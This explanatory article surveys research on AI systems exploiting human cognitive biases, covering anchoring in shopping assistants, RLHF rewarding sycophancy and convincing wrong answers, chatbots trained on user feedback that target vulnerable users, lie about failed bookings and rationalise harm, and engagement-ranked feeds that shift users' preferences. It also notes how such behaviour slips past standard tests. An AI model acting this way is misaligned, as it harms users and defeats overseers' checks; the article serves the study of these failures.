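# Undetected harms from AI systems that exploit human cognitive biases

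## What it means for an AI system to exploit a cognitive bias

An AI system exploits a cognitive bias when its output changes what a person believes or does through a predictable error in human judgement. The system may be a chatbot, a feed that ranks posts or a shopping assistant, and nobody needs to have planned the effect. Suppose a customer asks the AI assistant on a furniture shop's website about sofas. The assistant first shows her one at $1,400, and she buys another for $900. If the first one had cost $700, she would have spent $750 and been just as pleased.

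The first price acted as an anchor. People tend to judge later numbers by the first one they see, even when it should carry little weight. Anchoring is a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error in judgement or choice that recurs under known conditions. The assistant's output influenced the customer through that error, so this is a case of bias exploitation, and it cost her $150. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the deployer is the shop that put the model in front of customers. Possibly nobody at either company thought about anchoring, and the shop just kept the display order that brought in the most money.

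The sofa example is invented, but the effect is well documented in negotiations between people. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found that higher first offers went with higher final prices (a correlation of 0.62). One explanation is that people adjust away from the first number and stop too early. Another is that the number directs their attention to whatever would justify it, so that a buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 starts to notice the oak floors. The paper's own experiments supported the second explanation. They also showed that ambitious first offers angered some people, who then walked away. A moderately high price is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than an outrageous one.

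It is less certain how far this applies to a shopper. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. But the effect shrank or disappeared when the anchor was a random number or when participants had incentives, and a shopper spending her own money has an incentive. The first price she sees, unlike a random number, also tells her something about what sofas cost, so part of the shift may be sensible learning.

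### The biases in question

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), which proposes AI systems that take account of cognitive biases, reports that psychologists have catalogued roughly 200 of them. Many arise from heuristics, the simplifying rules people use to decide quickly. Six matter most for AI systems that influence people without anyone noticing.

| Bias | What happens | Everyday example |
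|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it | After a $90 bottle at the top of the wine list, $45 looks modest |
| Confirmation bias | People look for and believe evidence that fits what they already think | Someone set on a car reads its good reviews and skips the bad ones |
| Present bias | A small reward now beats a larger one later | One more episode at midnight, with an alarm due at six |
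| Automation bias | People rely too heavily on automated recommendations | A driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign |
| Default effects | People keep whatever option is already in place | An employee stays for decades in the pension plan her employer preselected |
| Taking fluency or confidence for accuracy | A smooth or assured statement seems truer than a halting one | A tourist trusts the stranger who points at once over the one who stops to think |

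Several biases can act together. The sofa price is an anchor, and because it comes from a machine, a customer prone to automation bias may give it more weight than a salesman's opening figure. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe such over-reliance as a critical problem in fields such as healthcare and law. Biases known from dealings between people may not all work as strongly between a person and a machine, though, and Gulati and colleagues called this an open question in 2022.

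Appealing to a mental shortcut exploits it only when the shortcut misleads. Picking a brand one recognises, for example, is reasonable when well-known brands really are better.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the terms this way and contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. If the assistant explains that the more expensive sofa has a hardwood frame, and that is true and relevant, it persuades rationally.

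Other definitions focus on awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as goal-directed influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as exploiting weaknesses in judgement, often covertly. The second definition is safer because it doesn't require the influence to be hidden. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) gives the examples of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing and subscriptions that are tedious to cancel. People may recognise these tactics and still be influenced by them. Plenty of hidden influence is also harmless, so whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether anyone detects it.

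Deception is the special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief, for instance by claiming that only one sofa is left when the warehouse is full. Manipulation can also use only true statements, as when someone who wants to stop a friend from flying tells him about recent plane crashes.

A nudge steers a choice by arranging the options, without removing any of them or changing what they cost. In the standard example, registering people as organ donors unless they opt out produces far more donors than asking them to opt in. People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. One disputed case is a surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of the equivalent 10% fatality rate, which leads more patients to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms count as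 manipulation.

Defenders of nudging reply that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to put one number first, and the shopping assistant has to show one sofa first. The encyclopedia's counter-example is a man on a packed train who uses the inevitable jostling as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The shove is not justified just because passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. This counter-example applies to a person who chooses a framing because it will sway people, but it leaves open how to judge a framing that software chose without anyone knowing.

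### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined that case in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that definitions of manipulation vary along four axes. A machine can meet the criteria on some of these axes without meeting them on the others.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues define this formally using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from a system's decisions, through the parts of the world those decisions affect, to the quantity that training maximises. There is an incentive to control some feature X if a path from decision to reward runs through X. Suppose that at time *t* a recommender shows posts *a_t* to a user in state *s_t* (her mood, habits and tastes) and receives a reward *r_t*, such as a click. If training maximises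 only *r_t*, her future state doesn't affect the result. If it maximises the sum *r_t* + *r_{t+1}* + …, there is a path *a_t* → *s_{t+1}* → *r_{t+1}*, so a post can raise the total by making her more likely to click later. A system may still not act on an incentive, because with too little data or training it may never find the behaviour that raises its reward.

*Intent*, as used here, means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves its objective. The term doesn't imply consciousness. One proposal, modelled on criminal law, sets four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will bring about the result, and the result benefits it. Checking the third condition requires some knowledge of what the system predicts, which is hard to determine for a language model. Another approach is to change how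 the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her whether she is aware of it is unreliable, because people may misunderstand the system and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

Under one definition in the literature, an action *harms* a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The definition is difficult to apply because it requires choosing what to compare her with. Her earlier self is an unsuitable baseline because people change anyway, and a good news feed is supposed to change what its readers believe. Comparing her with someone who never used the system requires deciding what she would have used instead.

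### Whether manipulation needs intent

The sofa case shows how the other three axes can be present without intent. The shop cannot easily record whether customers are glad of their purchase a year later, so it records revenue per visit. Revenue per visit is a proxy measure, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the real aim. The harder anyone optimises a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from that aim.

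To raise revenue, the shop runs an A/B test, which randomly shows some visitors a new version of the page and the others the old one. The new version shows the most expensive sofa first. Because visitors are assigned at random, any difference in spending between the groups beyond random variation must come from the page. Klenk notes that commercial tools can run such a test and then install the winning design automatically. That design may increase spending through anchoring without anyone knowing.

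Training can put similar pressure on a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. Carroll and colleagues infer that, without constraints, this training gives a system an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation.

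Many people would refuse to call the sofa page manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account defines manipulation as trying to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and an automatic test doesn't try to trick anyone. The word also implies blame, which requires someone to be responsible. Carroll and colleagues add a practical worry about dropping intent from the definition. A system that tries out actions at random might once do something covert and harmful by accident, and "manipulation" seems too strong a word for that.

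One answer is to loosen the requirement. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, holds that it is enough to aim at getting one's way while being reckless about the means. Klenk goes further and drops the bad intention. On his view, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its means was not chosen in order to give the person reasons. This definition fits the A/B test well, and an outsider can apply it by looking at what the software optimises. But it also covers a button colour that wins the test because it increases sales. In law, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention to an AI system from its designer, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects. Some philosophers instead keep the strict definition and say that software exerts only "manipulation-like" influence.

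Researchers can measure the effect without settling any of this. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that applied ethics can often skip the definition, pick out the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the sofa example, that feature is the order of prices. A researcher can assign customers to different price orders and compare what they pay and how many return the sofa, and the result will be the same whatever the shop intended. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame or what a regulator has to prove.

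### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm is a resulting loss, such as a worse purchase, a false belief or a damaged relationship. A customer who dismisses a manipulative pitch suffers only process harm, while one who follows honest advice that turns out badly suffers a loss but no process harm. This distinction explains why a good outcome does not clear a manipulator of wrongdoing, since most philosophers think it is at least somewhat wrong to manipulate people even for their own good.

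When nobody intended to exploit a bias, process harm is harder to defend as a concept than outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues' definition requires deliberate circumvention, and a critic could say that an unplanned page layout wrongs no one, however it works. Outcome harm doesn't depend on intent, because the $150 is lost either way.

In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by counting how often a model used manipulative cues (its propensity), and outcome harm by comparing changes in people's beliefs and behaviour with those in a control group (its efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a model that rarely uses manipulative cues could still have a large effect on what people believe or do.

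They also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm across a society. If a shop's page costs each customer $4, no customer has much reason to look into it, but the total loss over a million purchases is $4 million.

### Undetected by whom

"Undetected" can mean that someone missed the influence, or noticed it but missed the harm. Whether a harm counts as undetected also depends on who is looking, because the parties involved have different pieces of the evidence.

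The user sees the price but not the order that other customers got, so she has nothing to compare her choice with. She may know that shops try to sell her things and still have no idea that this price influenced her, or even that software chose it.

The developer sees training scores and test results, mostly from before any customer uses the model. Much of that testing now relies on an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. The judge can process far more conversations than people could read, but it has only the text, which can be a poor guide to whether a message is manipulative. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. A quoted price of $1,400 provides even less evidence.

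The deployer of an AI system has the best data but the least reason for alarm, because its records show the increase in revenue and not the customer's loss. Users sometimes notice a problem first. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered people. Users can see flattery in a conversation, but they don't make similar complaints about the order of a price list.

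Regulators have the least access to the evidence. Carroll and colleagues observe that the large platforms keep their recommender systems private and have little incentive to open them to investigators, since proof of manipulation would damage the company. Legal powers to demand records may not be enough either, because a company that personalises its pages can generate so many versions that it cannot monitor them all or recover the one a particular customer saw.

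## How training on human approval rewards appeals to bias

Training a chatbot on human ratings can teach it to exploit biases even if nobody intends this, just as a furniture shop's A/B test can settle on a page that works through anchoring. People rate some answers highly because they are correct and others because they are long, confident or agreeable, and the ratings don't show which reason applied. A model that learns from them may pick up feedback gaming, which is behaviour that raises people's ratings without serving them better.

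### The training loop

RLHF starts with the model writing several answers to the same prompt, which differ in content, length and tone partly by chance. Raters compare two answers at a time and pick the one they prefer. Because people are too slow to judge every answer, training relies on a reward model that predicts their choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores *d* points higher than another has a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)) of winning the comparison. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

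The last step makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealised version of this step, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. At β = 1, if one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7. The developer can then collect ratings on the new model's answers and repeat the process.

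Developers want correct answers, but they collect ratings from people working under time pressure and then train the AI on a reward model's predictions of those ratings. Both the ratings and the predictions are proxies for correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses because it learns to imitate their judgments.

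The data usually don't include the raters' reasons either. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the two answers and a label for the preferred one. The paper's hypothesis is that changes in a rater's state shift the labels, whereas a common assumption is that raters share a stable preference and their disagreements are noise around it. If the hypothesis is right, averaging over more labels would not necessarily remove the error.

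### A worked example

A customer asks a shopping assistant whether a sofa will fit through her door. The assistant drafts 16 answers, a rater scores each one, and the shop keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of *q*, the quality the rater perceives, and *b*, the bias appeal, which is the points an answer gains for length, confidence or flattery. In this example, *q* and *b* are independent and normally distributed across answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5.

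The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The total score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, so the winning answer scores about 1.97 points more than an average one. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so perceived quality accounts for about 1.58 of those points and bias appeal for about 0.40.

Now suppose the customer asks whether the sofa will last ten years. The rater could check the width of a door but can barely judge durability, so the standard deviation of *q* drops to 0.2. The winner's lead shrinks to 0.95 points, with 0.13 from *q* and 0.82 from *b*. Bias appeal has doubled, although the rater is no more biased than before, and it grows most on the questions people are worst at judging.

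Actual quality still improves in this example. If the answers differ in quality as much as before but the rater registers only a fifth of the difference, selection raises actual quality by 0.66 standard deviations instead of 1.58. Selection can make answers worse only if quality and appeal are negatively correlated, as they are when the truth about a sofa is disappointing. In the durability case, quality falls once the correlation between *q* and *b* drops below −0.4. In the door case, quality would not fall at any correlation, because the rater's view of quality varies more than the bias appeal does.

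Shapira and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't assume normal distributions. Let *g* be any measurable trait of an answer, such as whether it flatters the user, and let *U* be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. Keeping the highest-scoring of *N* answers changes the average of *g* by *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)), where Cov is the covariance across the model's original answers. With *N* = 16, the weight *U*^15 is about 0.46 for an answer at the 95th percentile and 0.00003 for one at the median. So a trait spreads if it is common among the very top scorers, even if the typical answer with that trait scores badly. Selection can add little flattery if the model almost never flatters anyone to begin with.

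### Which features raters over-reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists biases toward length and fluency among the common errors in preference data. Longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer a fluent answer even when it is wrong. Answers that agree with the user also appeal to confirmation bias.

Each of the three can be a sign of quality. A longer answer may cover more, and an expert often has good reason to sound sure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes such features as partially informative, which makes it hard to remove them from a reward without also removing something useful.

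Shapira and colleagues measured how strongly reward models favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, either as a tentative guess or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

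The team then kept the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. As the batches grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured it and fell where the reward favoured correction. Selecting more strongly for reward can therefore make a model more sycophantic or more truthful, depending on the reward. The scores come from reward models, so they show what training would encourage and are only indirect evidence of what people liked.

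Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Ordinary users do both when they give an answer a thumbs-up.

The features are also correlated with one another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts describing a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A preference for long answers may therefore reduce sycophancy slightly, and a developer who corrects for length could remove that effect.

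### Making wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people, an effect they call unintended sophistry. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

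Training raised approval but hardly improved correctness. After training, evaluators approved 65.1% of wrong answers on QuALITY, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% on APPS, up from 29.6%. On QuALITY, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier model had often contradicted itself. On APPS, its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

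The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for actual correctness. When that model was wrong, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect.

The reward was more flawed than the paper made clear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and re-ran part of the experiment. On QuALITY, the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. The trained model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

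Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two QuALITY set-ups with a newer model, the full stories, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original pattern must have depended on the older model or the original prompts.

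Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of many rating jobs, but the critics point out that the paper never mentioned this. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

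The human figures are still useful evidence of how often people in a hurry miss a well-argued error, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that makes such errors. In the terms of the worked example, the QuALITY experiment reduced the spread of perceived quality to almost zero, so training had little left to select for except bias appeal.

### Training on users' own reactions

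Developers can also train on reactions from users, such as thumbs-up clicks, which cost nothing to collect. This gives a model more to exploit, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation and the model can adapt to each of them. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so training rewards only tricks that work on raters in general.

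Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users, played by language models, who rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This is an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers built four environments:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit and approved of replies that encouraged it.
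- In booking assistance, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure.
- In conversations about a risky step, such as trying a drug, users were undecided, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own views.

After each round, training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but within a few rounds it began to encourage the habits, report failed bookings as successful and leave out the dangers of risky steps. In the political conversations, where it had been sycophantic from the start, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

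Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly marked down replies that encouraged it. Only 2% rewarded such replies, and the background notes on these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still targeted them when the notes no longer suggested gullibility, so it could pick up on other differences between the two groups.

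Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user was exploitable. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained and original models were indistinguishable on these tests. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger exploitative behaviour, and averaging over many users hides it.

The attempted fixes sometimes made matters worse. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking environment, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which avoids the bad rating just as well and is harder to recognise as a fault.

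The researchers also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful encouragement as for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who argue themselves into what they already want to do. This reasoning might reassure a developer who read it to check for bad intent.

One objection to the user-feedback study by Williams and colleagues is that it used simulated users and small models. They reply that only a small minority of real users needs to behave like the exploitable simulated ones, and that an experiment on real people seeking help with drug use would be unethical. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite Wen's human study as a conservative estimate, reasoning that paid raters are harder to exploit than users. Critics have since weakened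 that last argument considerably, including Micah Carroll, who co-led the user-feedback study. The argument about a small minority of users holds up better, although it assumes that these users leave enough feedback for a model to learn to target them.

Both 2024 studies used models that are small by current standards. A later experiment at Meta involved real users and a 70-billion-parameter model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user would put a heart on a Meta AI reply, as users did for about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of the chatbot for helpfulness and safety, giving hearts no weight, a little weight or more weight. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the heaviest weighting raised the rate of hearts by 28% but lowered helpfulness scores by 16%, while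 the lighter weighting lowered them by 4%.

The replies became more cheerful, and training also led the model to say goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the unweighted version and 2.8% from the most heavily weighted one, which in some conversations said goodbye in every reply. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so replies with a farewell were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart.

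This was feedback gaming in a live product, but it is less clear that it exploited a bias. A farewell gets a high predicted score because of when people give hearts, and it need not distort anyone's judgement. The cheerful tone is a more plausible case. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. But some users may have preferred a warmer chatbot, and a count of hearts can't distinguish that preference from a bias.

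The researchers could see the goodbyes, much as users could see the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found would be much harder to spot in such data. If 2% of users were exploitable and reacted as rarely as everyone else, only about 2 replies in 100,000 would get a heart from an exploitable user.

### Remedies in training

In the worked example, a developer can reduce the damage by lowering the points that answers earn for appealing to bias or by helping raters judge quality.

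Penalising a known bias is the more direct approach, but training may then reinforce a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success.

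They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can give identical results whether a fix has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected. To tell the difference, a developer has to measure several features at once in the answers that the retrained model writes. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published fixes they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. The proof doesn't depend on model size, but the experiment covers one small model and one reward model, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not carry over to larger systems.

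Training can also include a penalty for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. It equals (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative, where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over answers that endorse the user's mistake and *m*₀ is the same average over answers that correct it. The penalty cancels any advantage agreement had and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

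They have not trained a model with this formula, although they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Detecting agreement is difficult because an answer can endorse a mistake just by leaving out the facts that contradict it. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to evade it.

Delaying feedback gives raters more to judge. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat hasn't yet used the product. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shop in which each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which of three products met it. They scored a purchase at −1 if it missed the requirement and at up to 1 if it met it, with more points for a lower price. Buying nothing scored 0.

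When customers rated the assistant right after the chat, their satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. In a second version, the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, and satisfaction and the purchase score rose together. Falsely claiming that a television has an 8K picture doesn't improve the assistant's rating if the rater learns the truth before rating. The simulation can help even when it contains errors, provided that it doesn't rely on the assistant's claims.

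Language models played the customers in these training runs, and the assistants had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, though an online study with people also favoured the delayed ratings. Hindsight helps only with losses that the customer can recognise afterwards, such as a missing feature. A customer who overpaid for a sofa because of an anchor might rate it just as highly a year later. To reveal that loss, the simulation would also have to show her the purchase she would have made without the anchor.

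Developers can also help raters directly. Wen and colleagues list several methods, including splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a second model criticise an answer and having two models debate it. They noted in 2024 that most studies of these methods had not tested them on errors that mislead people. The re-run by Chandna and colleagues offers indirect support for better-informed evaluation, because restoring the full stories raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. But the same change also let the trained model read the stories, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

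## How ranking by engagement exploits impulsive choices

Paid raters compare two answers before choosing one, but social media users often click, watch, like or reply on impulse. Social media companies rank posts mostly by engagement, which includes these actions. Their recommender systems (the software that picks what each user sees) treat engagement as a sign of what the user wants. Watching one more video at midnight therefore counts as a preference for more videos, even if nobody at the company has thought about present bias.

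### From predictions to a ranking

For each post that could appear in a feed, the system predicts how likely this user is to click, like, reply and so on. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They describe the core of the ranking as a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + …

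The highest-scoring posts go to the top. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, but the weights still strongly affect the ranking. X, formerly Twitter, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a feed scores posts only on likes and replies, with a like worth 1 point and a reply worth 27. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154. She has a 2% chance of liking a post that insults her political party and a 1% chance of replying to it, so that post scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. She sees the insult first, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

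Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. It works when people choose what they want, but the companies have known for years that people often don't. In a 2018 post cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

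Short experiments make this problem worse, and companies usually decide whether to launch a change after only one or two weeks of testing. Facebook once removed several quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. In both cases, a test lasting a few weeks would have favoured the worse content.

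### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model of this mistake. They assume a company that only wants its users to be happy, so the profit motive can't explain the result. In their analogy, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly all the potato chips, and a kind host refills the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

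The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and whose preferences count as the user's own. She sees one item after another, and four parameters describe what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
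- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v̄* − *W*. She then stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reacting, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each costing her *W*. The expected session length *T* and the expected value *S* are therefore:

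*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't open the app if *S* would be negative.

For example, someone who watches short videos in bed might have *W* = 1, *v̄* = 1.5, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5. On average she watches ten videos she is glad of and one she isn't, so *T* = 11 and *S* = 5 − 1 = 4. The company then favours videos that end on a cliffhanger, which raises *p* to 0.8 and changes nothing else. She now watches four unwanted videos on average, so *T* = 14 and *S* = 1. Her time on the app has risen by 27%, and its value to her has fallen by 75%.

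The company sees only the 14. It would see the same number if it had left *p* at 0.5 and raised *q* to 0.923 by finding videos that held her interest for longer, but *S* would then be 5.5. If the company keeps making its videos more moreish, her sessions lengthen until *p* reaches about 0.83, where engagement peaks and the app is worth nothing to her. Beyond that, *S* is negative and she quits altogether.

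Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that *v̄* rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The user is best off at *p* = 0.55, with sessions of about 11 videos, while engagement peaks at *p* = 0.90, with sessions of nearly 20 videos and no value left for her. Increasing engagement therefore benefits the user up to a point, but the company can't identify that point from session length alone.

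The model assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of the app. Someone who underestimates how impulsive she is might keep coming back even though the app leaves her worse off, and the company wouldn't be warned of the problem by her leaving. It is also debatable whether people's reflective judgments should always override their impulses, since people sometimes enjoy an evening of silly videos and disapprove of it only out of guilt.

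### Changing users to make them predictable

This model treats the user's tastes as fixed, but a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period also has an incentive to change them. Suppose a user likes football and cookery equally and watches half of the videos she sees on either. If showing her football videos for a month leads her to watch 90% of them and ignore cookery, the system can then show her only football and get almost twice as many views, even if she is no happier.

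*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) formalises this incentive. It represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u_t* and her engagement with an item *x_t* as the product *u_t*ᵀ*x_t*, which is large when the item matches her tastes. Ordinary metrics add up engagement using her preferences at each moment, so a system that completely overwrote her tastes would still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

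To expose such changes, they also score the items she chose by the preferences she started with and by those she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random. They treat the change under random recommendations as an approximation of natural change.

The experiment used simulated users whose choices were less random when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. A myopic recommender maximised engagement only at the next step, while a long-horizon one used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole sequence. A third recommender, also long-horizon, earned part of its reward from the two alternative scores.

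| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that its choices appealed to them, although those choices would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The myopic system also shifted preferences, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might find hard to accept.

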